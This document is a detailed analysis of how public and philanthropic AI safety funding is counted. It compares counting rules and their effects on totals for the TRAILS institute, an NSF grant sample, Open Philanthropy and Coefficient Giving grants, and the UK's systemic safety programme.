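The public health certificate is a doubtful case even under the inclusive rule because it includes both research on how students' trust changes and the writing of four courses, which is teaching. Any split between the two would be a guess.

### How the 2025 round compares

A year earlier, TRAILS (2025) awarded just over $750,000 to seven teams, in grants of $50,000 to $150,000. This round had more technical work. One team is building an open-source framework for auditing large language models, and another is collecting difficult questions about images to compare AI models with skilled people. Both projects would count under the technical-only rule.

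Two more projects combine tests of AI with studies of people. In one, members of the public compete to find flaws in models such as ChatGPT, while researchers track how competing changes participants' trust. The other uses data from the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires to study how people decided to evacuate, and aims to measure and improve the trustworthiness of language models in disasters.

The remaining three are social research on how families think about AI, how established fields divide responsibility for safety among different organisations, and how potential jurors judge similarity in copyright cases about AI. The inclusive rule would count the copyright study as research on AI's social effects, but many people would be surprised to find it in a safety total.

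The technical-only sum is $100,000 to $300,000 if only the auditing framework and the image questions count as technical, and $300,000 to $600,000 if the wildfire study and the public competitions are also included in full. The technical share of the 2025 round could therefore be from 13 to 80 percent, compared with 8 to 31 percent in 2026. Under the purpose rule, the sum is again $0 based on the announced aims, although a safety funder could easily want an auditing tool for language models.

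Read literally, the technical-only rule would also count a September 2024 grant that few people would call safety research. Maryland Today's *New AI Seed Grants Support Trustworthy Tech* describes the round, which gave $685,000 to five teams. One team planned to modify AI teaching tools to cover vocal music, visual arts and physical education. The rule would count this project because it changes an AI system, so an analyst would need to add that the work must also reduce some harm. Wei also received a grant in this round, for making self-driving cars safer, and it raises the same questions as his drone project.

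According to TRAILS, the teaching project led to further grants, including $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and Walton Family Foundation to improve maths instruction. That is more than TRAILS has spent on all its seed grants. An analyst who counted the original grant as safety funding would have to decide whether to count the follow-on money too.

### From seed grants to $20 million

The seed grants are too small a share of TRAILS's funding to show how the rest is divided. The institute's published history lists eight grants worth $1.5 million for 2024, seven worth $750,000 for 2025, and the five from 2026. The 2024 figure probably covers only the first round, announced that January. If it also included the five grants from September, the other three would average more than $270,000, almost double the largest September grant. Adding the September round separately brings seed grants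 to about $3.45 million by August 2026, or 17 percent of the $20 million. Without that addition, the share is 14 percent.

So more than four-fifths of the award goes to things other than seed grants, such as the four strands' core research, education and administration. Broniatowski has said seed funding has fallen because TRAILS is moving money from new ideas to projects that have already shown promise. The seed grants would understate the technical share of the award if those projects are mostly technical, and overstate it if they are mostly social.

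Any figure for the whole institute therefore needs an assumption about how the money divides. The table below spreads the $20 million evenly over five years, which gives $4 million a year, and applies three splits. **The splits are illustrative, and none of them comes from TRAILS's accounts:**

- The equal-strands split gives a quarter of the money to each of the four research strands and nothing to education. Only Goldstein's strand counts as technical.
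- The seed-grant split follows the number of grants in August 2026, with 20 percent for technical research, 60 percent for social research and 20 percent for education.
- The technical-heavy split assumes 50 percent for technical research, 40 percent for social research and 10 percent for education, since NSF insisted on foundational AI research.

| Counting method | Technical-only rule, per year | Purpose rule, per year | Inclusive rule, per year |
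| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole-grant, main aim judged social | $0 | $0 | $4.0 million |
| Whole-grant, main aim judged technical | $4.0 million | $0 | $4.0 million |
| Fractional, equal strands | $1.0 million | $0 | $4.0 million |
| Fractional, seed-grant pattern | $0.8 million | $0 | $3.2 million |
| Fractional, technical-heavy | $2.0 million | $0 | $3.6 million |

If grants are counted whole, the technical-only figure for TRAILS is either zero or the full grant, and for an institute like this both are almost certainly wrong. Which one is used depends on what the counter judges the main aim to be. TRAILS describes its vision as moving AI from "tech first" to "people first", which suggests a social aim. But the first goal in NSF's award abstract is to change how people design and develop AI systems, which a reader could fairly call technical.

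The fractional figures span a narrower range, from $0.8 million to $2 million, even though the splits are guesses. They also depend on the boundaries between strands. Counting Broniatowski's strand as technical, because it tests explanations of AI systems, would double the equal-strands figure from $1 million to $2 million.

Suppose an analyst has already found $40 million a year in other safety spending. TRAILS would add nothing to that total under the purpose rule and 8 to 10 percent under the inclusive rule. Under the technical-only rule, it would add 2 to 5 percent with fractional counting, and either nothing or 10 percent with whole-grant counting. These differences are small for a single institute. They matter more if an analyst adds up many mixed institutes under the same label, because the errors are then all in the same direction.

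The zeros in the purpose-rule column are uncertain because they are based on a judgement, made from an abstract and short project descriptions, that no part of TRAILS aims to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. NSF noted in its call that trust becomes a much more complex problem as researchers pursue general AI, and some of the core technical research may address this problem. If 5 percent of the institute's work had such an aim, fractional counting would add $200,000 a year, but whole-grant counting would still add nothing.

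The year to which the money is assigned can affect the total as much as the rule does. According to HigherGov, the government committed $2.25 million at the start and a total of $17,190,049 by September 2025, for work that runs from June 2023 to May 2028. An analyst who applied the inclusive rule, counted whole grants and relied on the announcement could add $20 million to a safety total for 2023. Spreading the award evenly would add $4 million for a full year, and counting only the initial commitment would add $2.25 million.

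## A count of US science foundation grants that had no ELSI category

TRAILS is a single award. Measuring how much of a whole agency's AI money goes to ELSI research requires classifying hundreds of awards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* came close to doing this for NSF. It estimated that 10 to 15 percent of the AI money it examined went to trustworthy AI in each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. But it had no category for law, ethics or social science, so its results can't be used to calculate the ELSI share.

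The count is also historical. It stops in September 2022, two months before the release of ChatGPT.

### How the analysts sorted 500 grants

NSF had not published its own breakdown, so the analysts started from its online award database. They searched for grants from the computer science directorate, NSF's main funder of AI research, using nine terms, including "machine learning", "computer vision" and "NLP" (natural language processing). The search returned about 1,000 grants a year. Many had little to do with AI, because the analysts preferred to search broadly and remove irrelevant grants by hand.

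They gave each grant a random number and kept the 100 lowest in each year, for a sample of 500 out of roughly 5,000 grants. Then they read each sampled grant's title and abstract and assigned it a primary research direction. Some grants also got a secondary or tertiary one.

The analysts counted four research directions as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability, fairness, and privacy. They added two more categories for comparison. "Capabilities" covered work that makes AI better at some task, and shared resources such as university computing clusters. "Applications" covered work that uses existing AI techniques in another field, such as climatology. They labelled grants that weren't focused on AI "other" and excluded them from the calculation.

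| Research direction | Share of AI funds | Closest strategy in the 2023 national plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robustness and safety | About 6% | Safety and security |
| Interpretability and explainability | About 2% | ELSI, with some overlap with safety |
| Fairness | About 2% | ELSI |
| Privacy | Rose from under 1% to 5% or 6% | ELSI, with some overlap with safety |
| Law, ethics and social science | No category | ELSI |

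The right-hand column, which is not part of the analysts' own scheme, shows that they did count some research that is ELSI in the White House's sense. They left out the part of the ELSI strategy that resembles the genome programme.

The headline figure of 10 to 15 percent counts the full value of each grant whose primary aim is trustworthy AI. Including every grant with at least a partial focus on trustworthy AI raises the share to about 18 percent over the five years. This is an upper bound, because it includes the full value of grants whose main aim may be something else, such as a faster vision model. Fractional counting, which includes only the part of each grant spent on trustworthy AI, would give a lower figure. It could fall below the headline share if many of the grants with trustworthy AI as their primary aim also spent money on other things.

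The Federation of American Scientists put NSF's AI research funding at nearly $800 million a year. If the computer science directorate's shares held across the agency, grants primarily aimed at trustworthy AI received $80 million to $120 million a year, and up to $144 million if grants with it as a partial aim are included. NSF's dedicated programmes on the subject came to about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of its AI research funding. An analyst who looked only for programmes with "fairness" or "safe" in their names would have missed most of the relevant grants. The same could be true of ELSI research, but this count can't show it because it had no ELSI category.

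The analysts' final figures for privacy conflict, though their starting figures are compatible. In their summary, they report a rise from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent, but in their findings, they report a rise from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022. The analysts didn't identify a cause for the increase, which came mostly around fiscal year 2020.

If the other three directions had together held steady at about 10 percent, growth in privacy research would have raised the total from about 10 percent to 15 or 16 percent. The analysts saw no trend in the total, so at least one of the other three must have been low in the later years or high in the early ones.

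### Where an ELSI grant would have gone

The analysts based their categories mainly on NIST's definition of trustworthy AI, which includes "accountable and transparent" as a characteristic. Transparency clearly fits the interpretability category, but no category clearly covers accountability. Accountability is also the characteristic that most often requires legal expertise, since someone has to decide who answers for a system's mistakes and to whom.

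The search also excluded some ELSI research before any grants were sorted, because it didn't cover NSF's social science directorate. A law professor or sociologist with a project on AI would often apply there.

The computer science directorate does fund some ELSI work, and the nine search terms would have caught part of it. The search could have missed a proposal about "algorithmic accountability" or "automated decisions" if its abstract never mentioned AI or machine learning. The analysts also warned that they may have missed aims that appeared only in the full application. For example, the abstract for a robotics grant could easily omit an ethicist whose work makes up a tenth of the grant.

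The grants that survived the search then met a test based on models. The fairness category, for example, was for work "directly geared at making models themselves less biased". Here is where five invented grants would probably have landed, judging by the definitions:

| Grant from the computer science directorate | Likely category | Counted as trustworthy AI? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tool that finds racial bias in a bail algorithm | Fairness | Yes |
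| An experiment on whether patients understand an AI system's explanations | Interpretability | Yes |
| A survey of public trust in AI, with software to analyse the answers | Applications | No |
| A legal study of who pays when an AI system injures someone | Other | No, and removed from the sample |
| Interviews with county officials about AI policy | Other | No, and removed from the sample |

The liability study is the hardest of these to classify. It is entirely about AI, so it doesn't belong in a category for grants that aren't. But it doesn't improve or use a model, and no other category fits better. A sorter might have put it under robustness and safety, reasoning that liability makes companies more careful.

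If the study did go into "other", it would be left out of both the AI total and the trustworthy share. Suppose a year's sample had 100 AI grants of equal size, with 12 on trustworthy AI and two on law and policy. Leaving out the two law and policy grants would give a trustworthy share of 12.2 percent, while counting them as trustworthy would give 14 percent. That difference of 1.8 percentage points comes to about $14 million a year on NSF's $800 million.

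The public trust survey is misclassified in a different way. It still counts toward the AI total, but as an application, the category the analysts contrasted with trustworthy AI. TRAILS funded a very similar project in 2026 as research on trust.

The four technical categories are reasonable for the analysts' question, which was whether NSF was funding research on the technical properties that officials kept praising in speeches. The analysts asked readers to treat the figures cautiously and said that the sorting relied heavily on individual judgement. It would be a mistake to use the 10 to 15 percent as the share of public AI money that goes to safety, or to assume that the other 85 to 90 percent contains no research on AI's social effects.

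One of their recommendations would also have made later counts harder to interpret. They suggested that NSF could ask every applicant for AI funding to explain how the project contributes to trustworthy AI, and tell reviewers to favour projects that do. Applicants would quickly learn to write their abstracts to match, so a repeat count would find many more grants with a secondary aim in trustworthy AI, whether or not the research had changed.

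### A sample too small for a small category

Adding an ELSI column would not have solved the problem, because 100 grants a year are too few to measure a small category.

Suppose ELSI research made up 2 percent of the AI grants, about the same as fairness, and all grants were the same size. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's result and the true share, is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* for a share *p* in a sample of *n* grants. For a sample of 100 grants, that is 1.4 percentage points, which is large relative to a share of 2 percent.

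If a sample of 100 grants included two ELSI grants, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would be about 0.2 to 7 percent, or roughly $2 million to $56 million of $800 million. If the true share were 2 percent every year, a yearly sample of 100 would have a 13 percent chance of including no ELSI grants. Over five years, the chance of this happening at least once is about even, and a reader could easily mistake that result for a funding cut.

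Pooling all five years reduces the standard error to 0.6 percentage points, and ten ELSI grants out of 500 would suggest a true share of roughly 1 to 4 percent. That estimate would be usable for the period as a whole, but it could not show whether funding was rising or falling.

The real errors are probably larger. The analysts drew 100 grants a year but then discarded those that weren't about AI. If they discarded half, the standard error on a 2 percent share would be 2 points. Drawing a tenth of a finite list reduces that error by about 5 percent. Grants also vary widely in size. In a sample of 99 grants averaging $500,000 and one $20 million institute, the institute would hold 29 percent of the money, and its category's share would jump that year.

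The same arithmetic applies to the results that the Federation of American Scientists did report. A true rise in the trustworthy share from 10 to 15 percent would be about one standard error, so the absence of a visible trend is weak evidence that NSF's priorities stayed the same. The increase in privacy funding is more convincing, at about two standard errors, but it was also the most striking of four series, which makes it more likely to be due to chance than if it had been the only one examined. Its starting share of 0.1 percent looks fragile. One average-sized grant in a sample of 100 is 1 percent of the money, so privacy research in the 2018 sample would have received only a tenth of an average grant.

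The analysts linked to a spreadsheet that lists the category they gave each grant in the sample. Someone could reclassify the same 500 abstracts with an added category for law, ethics and social science, and get at least a pooled estimate for the computer science directorate.

### Newer counts and where they draw the line

Some later counts of public grants include research on AI's effects but don't report it separately. The largest is the European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence*, which covers 1,048 projects from 2007 to 2022, worth about €2 billion. The council funds projects that researchers propose themselves in every field. The count includes projects that developed AI, applied it, or studied its effects.

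The European total would therefore include a legal study of AI liability, which the American count would have missed. But it would also include a biologist's project that uses machine learning to sort images of cells. The council's total covers AI research of every kind and does not show the share for projects on impacts.

Academic discipline is a poor substitute for the missing ELSI share. According to SwissCore's *Measuring the ERC's impact on AI Research*, a summary of the same portfolio, the social science and humanities projects are mostly in cognitive science, psychology and linguistics. A linguist who uses a neural network to study how children learn grammar would be in that group but isn't doing ELSI research. The portfolio's policy areas, which include democracy, employment, justice and law, are a closer match, but the justice category could include both a project that builds a tool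 for courts and a study of whether courts should use one.

The council also analysed the ethical issues that its AI projects raise, such as the rights of people whose data they use. This oversight is useful, but a medical AI project with good consent forms should not count as ELSI research, because it follows ethical rules without studying ethics.

In March 2026, the European Research Council's *ERC report shows frontier AI research can help deliver EU rules* presented an analysis of 238 health projects from the council's portfolio, with a total budget of €450 million. The council described the projects by medical use, such as early detection, diagnosis and treatment. It connected them to the EU's AI law and quoted a former vice-president on the need for accountability and human oversight, but it did not report what share went to research on either.

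The Australian Academy of Science used a much simpler boundary. It reported that the Australian Research Council put A$240 million into grants with AI field-of-research codes between 2010 and 2023. Counting by code is quick and doesn't require anyone to interpret abstracts, but the total depends on how each project was originally coded, so it would miss a study of AI liability filed under law.

A count with a real ethics category exists for research papers. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI and AI ethics conferences between 2020 and 2025. Each paper went into exactly one of four classes:

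- AI ethics, for harms that AI systems cause to people and groups, including discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.
- AI safety, for aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophe.
- Reliability and explainability, for narrower systems or ones already in use.
- General machine learning, for everything else.

Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. A paper can cost a thousand dollars or a million, so these shares don't directly measure funding.

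The classes would split the American analysts' version of trustworthy AI three ways. Fairness and privacy would mostly become ethics, robustness would mostly become reliability, and only work on highly capable systems would remain as safety, which is close to the purpose rule. An NSF grant for making a vision system work in fog could therefore be "robustness and safety" in one count and not safety in the other. Silva described the definitions as the study's main design decision, and the language models applied them rather than inferring the meaning of safety from the papers.

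Even this scheme has no natural category for some ELSI research. A survey of public trust doesn't necessarily study a harm, so it might be classified as general machine learning. The papers also come from conferences, 97.5 percent of them from technical ones, whereas much legal scholarship appears in law journals.

The method would also work on grants, and it would remove the sampling problem. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) used a language model to classify 8,642 of 8,715 NSF education awards from 1990 to 2020, based on their titles and abstracts. The other 73 were excluded, mostly because the abstract was missing or too short. Classifying the computing grants that the American analysts found would be a smaller job, since there are about 5,000 of them.

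A full count would still contain classification errors. The education researchers told the model to choose exactly one category for each proposal, based on its main intellectual purpose. This whole-grant counting works badly for a mixed institute like TRAILS. To measure ELSI research, it would be better to have the model identify each abstract's secondary aims as well, as the American analysts did by hand.

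## How philanthropic safety funders count governance research

Philanthropic tallies of AI safety spending have had non-technical categories since at least 2017, whereas the analysts who sorted NSF's grants had no category for law, ethics or social science. The philanthropic tallies normally include governance research, usually provided that either the researchers or the funder wants to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI.

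### The 2017 survey

In February 2017, the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, published *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. It estimated spending on AI safety at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had safety programmes.

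CEA also split the money by type of work, in millions of dollars:

| Type of work | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety | 0.95 | 2.35 | 4.66 | 5.66 |
| Strategy | 0.80 | 0.93 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| Ethics | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Outreach | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.10 |
| Rationality training | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | Not estimated |
| **Total** | **1.75** | **3.28** | **6.56** | **9.09** |
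| Technical share of total | 54% | 72% | 71% | 62% |

The strategy row is the closest match to what funders now call governance research. The technical-only rule would remove 46 percent of the 2014 total and 29 percent of the 2016 total, so the choice of rule already mattered when the field had little funding.

The forecast in CEA's table is $1.4 million lower than the $10.5 million in the text. Most of the gap comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking. CEA didn't have the center's figures for 2017, so it assumed $1 million for its charts and wrote "tbd" in the table. About $0.4 million remains unexplained. CEA also described strategy spending as growing by about 20 percent in 2016, but its table shows a rise of 61 percent.

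CEA included the budgets of organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It selected self-described AI safety projects and others that people in the field had identified as AI safety. If only part of an organisation's work qualified, CEA estimated the fraction from its list of projects.

This test excluded much technical and social research, including work by computer scientists on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, and work on near-term AI policy. The $190,000 for ethics in 2016 therefore covers only the ethics projects that people in a small field recognised as their own, not all spending on AI ethics worldwide.

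### The boundary in later totals

An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, uses much the same boundary. It covers research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out work on jobs, fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation. This purpose rule includes policy research at places like the Centre for the Governance of AI but excludes most AI ethics work.

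The overview's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, including $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy. The total includes only part of some funders' giving. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave $19.9 million that year, and the total includes $13.2 million of it.

This rule is much harder to apply to universities. The overview puts academia's yearly contribution at between $220,000 and $64 million, excluding work that safety foundations pay for. The low end includes only academics with ties to the effective altruism movement, which CEA belongs to, and the high end adds researchers outside it. The compiler settled on about $1 million. If the true figure were near the high end, the 2024 total would be more than 50% larger.

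These tallies include some government programmes and omit others. The 2024 total includes $10 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the NSF programme that Open Philanthropy helped fund, but nothing for TRAILS. Adding TRAILS at $4 million a year would raise the total by less than 4 percent. The effect would be larger on the NSF entry in a mid-2026 history of the field that lists 79 grants and programmes worth $763.6 million. That entry is $20 million, all of it for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and including the $20 million award to TRAILS would roughly double it.

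One could defend this on the grounds that TRAILS has no stated aim of reducing severe risks. But the same list includes $10 million for a military programme on making machine learning robust to deception, which isn't obviously about severe risks from advanced AI either. It seems that technical work can qualify by its subject alone, while social research must also aim to reduce severe risks.

### When the funder's purpose is enough

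CEA looked at what organisations said they were trying to do, whereas Open Philanthropy went by its own reasons for making a grant.

Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" as its threshold, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such software doesn't have to be superintelligent. One of its examples was a set of narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended war. Open Philanthropy expected much of the work it funded to address more immediate questions, as long as the work had a decent chance of improving how transformative AI turns out.

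The funder was also frank that it often couldn't tell whether a policy would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy worked through what this uncertainty does to the value of a grant:

- A $1 million grant has a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60 percent chance of doing nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, or one unit per $25,000.
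- Another $1 million grant has the same 40 percent chance of success, but also a 20 percent chance of causing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is 20 units, or one unit per $50,000.

Open Philanthropy more often suspected that a grant might do harm when it funded governance than when it funded technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Counting grants by purpose is a reasonable way to measure safety spending, but the total then includes a $1 million grant in full even if its funder suspected it might do harm.

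Open Philanthropy's largest governance grant shows how the rule works. In January 2019 the funder gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the US government on technology and national security. CSET was set up to cover emerging technologies in general, with an initial focus on AI.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists the grant to the center (CSET) under potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy believed that national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, and that better advice could reduce those dangers. It also worried that CSET might draw attention to AI too early and prompt harmful regulation.

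In its own estimates, Open Philanthropy counted more than 90 percent of its $55 million grant to CSET as AI governance. CEA's 2017 test might have excluded the grant, since a think tank on security and emerging technology isn't explicitly working to prevent an AI takeover. The grant was more than eight times CEA's estimate of what the entire field spent in 2016, and whether it counts as safety funding depends on whose purpose the analyst uses.

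### How much of the total is governance

According to yearly figures in the mid-2026 history, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023. Technical safety received $24.6 million in 2023. Excluding governance would reduce the combined 2023 total of $43 million by about 43 percent.

The 43 percent is a share of only two of the history's several categories. The largest of the others is field-building, which includes fellowships, training and funds that make smaller grants. It accounts for $326.1 million of the $763.6 million in listed grants, partly because the compiler put large UK government programmes there. Fellowships for future civil servants and for machine learning engineers would both count as field-building, so an analyst applying the technical-only rule would have to sort the grants in that category too.

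The two figures for 2023 may also cover little more than one donor's spending. Their $43 million is close to the $46 million that Open Philanthropy alone is thought to have spent on AI safety that year. The compiler took some yearly figures from donors' annual totals and others from individual grants, and warned readers never to add the two kinds together because that would count the same dollars twice. Some entries are announced budgets rather than money paid out.

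More seriously, the governance series seems to omit CSET. The history mentions CSET's $55 million grant as the largest governance grant of its period. But Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and, that August, $38.92 million over three years. Those two awards total $46.9 million, while the series has only $3.6 million for all governance in 2021.

Spreading the grants over time doesn't explain the gap. The original $55 million would come to $11 million a year, and the series has $1.5 million for 2020. Perhaps the underlying data puts CSET under another heading, such as security. Whatever the reason, restoring it changes both the size and the trend of governance funding, shown here in millions of dollars:

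| Year | Published series | Adding CSET in the year of the award | Spreading CSET over the grants' terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| 2021 | 3.6 | 50.5 | 20.0 |
| 2022 | 10.3 | 10.3 | 34.3 |
| 2023 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 42.4 |

The last column leaves out the $8 million grant, because its announcement gives no term, and assumes that the published figures for 2022 and 2023 also omit CSET. On those assumptions, governance made up 63 percent of the two categories' combined funding in 2023, so an analyst who counted only technical research would exclude that share instead of 43 percent. Growth since 2020 would be a little over threefold, compared with twelvefold in the published series. Counting CSET's grants in the year they were awarded would instead make funding appear to collapse in 2022, when CSET was still spending the money.

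Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 makes up most of the $43.2 million that the history gives for the funder's technical safety spending that year. But Open Philanthropy guessed that between 35 and 90 percent of the grant supported governance. Counting that share as governance would remove between $10.5 million and $27 million from the technical total, leaving between $16.2 million and $32.7 million.

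So the 43 percent is probably too low for 2023, and it is not a reliable guide to other years, because a single large grant can move the share by 20 points.

### The totals for 2025 and 2026

The same choice now affects much larger sums. According to a mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders, Coefficient Giving made 226 safety grants totaling $400 million in 2025 and is expected to give about $1 billion in 2026. The funders listed in the digest together gave roughly $550 million in 2025, though some of that passed from one to another. The philanthropic total therefore depends largely on how Coefficient Giving labels its grants.

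The $400 million is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. According to Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, the AI fund supports technical safety, governance and policy, and building the field's capacity. The total includes governance, but the digest gives no separate figure for it.

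The funder's accounts for 2024 at least suggest a range. Estimates of its technical safety spending that year run from $28 million, based on its grants database, to about $50 million, the organisation's own figure. Setting these against the $63.6 million in the 2024 overview implies that between 21 and 56 percent of its safety money went to something other than technical research. Here is what would remain under the technical-only rule if shares in that range still applied:

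| Assumed non-technical share | Left of $400 million (2025) | Left of $1 billion (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 percent | $316 million | $790 million |
| 43 percent | $228 million | $570 million |
| 56 percent | $176 million | $440 million |

None of these shares comes from Coefficient Giving's accounts for 2025 or 2026. The top and bottom rows for 2025 differ by $140 million, enough to fund TRAILS at its current rate for 35 years.

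Giving clearly rose a great deal between 2024 and 2025, but the figures of $63.6 million and $400 million for those years don't show that safety research grew sixfold. The two figures cover different sets of grants, and a fund for catastrophic risks in general might also pay for work on pandemics.

### What counts as governance to a safety funder

Some of the governance money pays for technical research. Coefficient Giving invited proposals in six areas, one of which, "technical AI governance", covers model evaluations, ways of monitoring computing power, and cybersecurity to prevent model theft. Testing a model for dangerous abilities counts under the technical-only rule even if the funder calls it governance, so excluding every grant with "governance" in its title would leave out some research that should count.

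Open Philanthropy gave Oxford about $5.4 million over four years to create a programme in technical AI governance, which supports postgraduate students among other things. The funder's list of grants for potential risks from advanced AI also includes $70,000 for improving a mathematics benchmark and $240,597 for an initiative on export controls for AI chips. The list has no separate heading for governance, so someone would have to sort the entries by hand to identify the governance grants.

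Other governance grants fund work that has little to do with laboratory research. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, in collaboration with the grantmaker Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. Researchers, writers and meeting organisers can apply. A technical-only total would probably include very little of this money, and even the inclusive rule, which counts research, would leave out some of it.

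Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include liability laws, speed limits on AI development, and labelling requirements. A law school could study any of these as ethical, legal and societal research. The fund supports them because they might help humanity survive, so they count towards a total for safety funding.

Funders also make exceptions to their own condition. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, which mostly makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000, focuses chiefly on catastrophic risks but also welcomes applications on artificial sentience. Whether an AI system can suffer is a question for ethicists and philosophers of mind, and answering it wouldn't necessarily make a catastrophe less likely. The fund's main focus also includes governance after human-level AI arrives.

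The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a more awkward case because of the sums involved. The digest lists an estimated $250 million in safety grants from the foundation in 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. A university study of teenagers and chatbots that would be ELSI research if NSF funded it could be included in a philanthropic safety total if the foundation paid for it instead.

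### Funders missing from the tallies

The compilers mostly started with a list of funders. The overview concentrates on foundations linked to effective altruism and on leading AI companies, and CEA asked people in the field which projects to include. So a foundation that neither the compilers nor the people CEA asked consider a safety funder is likely to be missing, even if one of its grants would meet the purpose rule.

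CSET is again the clearest comparison, because other philanthropies have supported it alongside Open Philanthropy. CSET thanked the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large California grantmaker, and the Public Interest Technology University Network, a group of universities that promotes the use of technology for the public good. Neither is among the funders in the mid-2026 digest or history, though both supported the same organisation as Open Philanthropy and research on many of the same questions. By the time of its second large grant, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

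Suppose Hewlett and Open Philanthropy each gave CSET $1 million for a report on how governments should prevent accidents with military AI. A tally of grants from safety funders would include Open Philanthropy's $1 million but not Hewlett's. An analyst who classifies grants by the researchers' purpose would count both or neither. One who classifies them by the funder's purpose may be right to treat the two differently, but only after finding out why Hewlett gave the money.

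Most of CSET's funding probably came from Open Philanthropy. CSET called Open Philanthropy its main funder and expected more than $100 million in total for 2019 to 2025, a sum that Open Philanthropy's three grants alone would cover. If so, leaving out the other philanthropies would make little difference to CSET's total. It could make much more difference to the total for an institute on AI and civil rights that receives no money from safety funders.

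Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for AI safety projects, has compiled records of more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. It warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area tags and that they may be wrong. A grant on algorithmic discrimination could be in the database but left out of a safety total because of its tag, or it could be counted by mistake.

Sometimes one funder supports work on both sides of the boundary. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10 million to $30 million for work on how advances in AI affect health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries. The call supports research and policy work on both risks and benefits but excludes proposals simply to build new AI health tools, according to an Arizona State University notice, *Funding Opportunity* (2026). This focus is close to the genome programme's interest in how a technology reaches patients.

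Whether that money counts toward a safety total may depend on which of Coefficient Giving's funds it comes from. The digest's method would automatically include it if it came from the AI fund, but would leave it out if it came from a health fund. The money would be at most 3 percent of the $1 billion expected for 2026, but more than TRAILS's entire five-year award.

Similar projects can also be classified differently when a government funds one and a foundation funds the other. Coefficient Giving said its governance call might fund a database for tracking AI incidents. One of the TRAILS teams is using reports of real AI incidents to study how people react when AI fails. The database would count as safety if Coefficient Giving funded it to help prevent a catastrophe, while the government-funded study counts as ELSI.

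## The UK's systemic safety grants: social research funded as safety

In May 2024 the British government offered up to £8.5 million for research on how society copes with AI, and called all of it "systemic AI safety". The grants would come from the UK AI Safety Institute, which the government had launched the year before to test advanced AI models. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gives deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples of the risks. The government also wanted the research to help people benefit from AI, for example through higher productivity. That aim fits the US strategy on ELSI better than it fits most definitions of safety.

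Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined the institute on secondment to lead the programme with Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors. The institute asked for research on a much broader range of subjects than the catastrophic risks Avin's centre studies.

### What the institute meant by systemic safety

The AI Security Institute, as it is now called, defined systemic AI safety as a field that aims to understand and mitigate the broader societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". For misinformation, the institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* listed finding ways for people to trust genuine content, even when a lot of AI output is unreliable, as in scope, and training a model to give more factual answers as out of scope.

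On paper, the programme was close to the reverse of the technical-only rule, because it excluded work on the models themselves and invited work on nearly everything around them.

The suggested topics included how to pass incident reports from people who spot a risk to people who can act on it, and how the structure of the AI market affects systemic risk. Applicants could also help insurers price AI's harms, both the continuing ones that fall on particular communities and the rare, massive ones. Other suggestions were retraining workers, changing how teachers teach, and designing legal software with its users to make it fairer.

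US officials would probably have put most of this under ELSI, as they did with AI's effects on work and schooling. A philanthropic funder would call the insurance and incident-reporting topics governance research, and would count them as safety if the aim was to prevent a catastrophe.

The institute had a decent reason for its label. It linked systemic safety to sociotechnical research, but also to safety science, the branch of engineering that studies how to make systems and infrastructure safer. An engineer investigating a rail crash looks at shift patterns and management as well as the brakes, and most people would accept that these are safety matters too.

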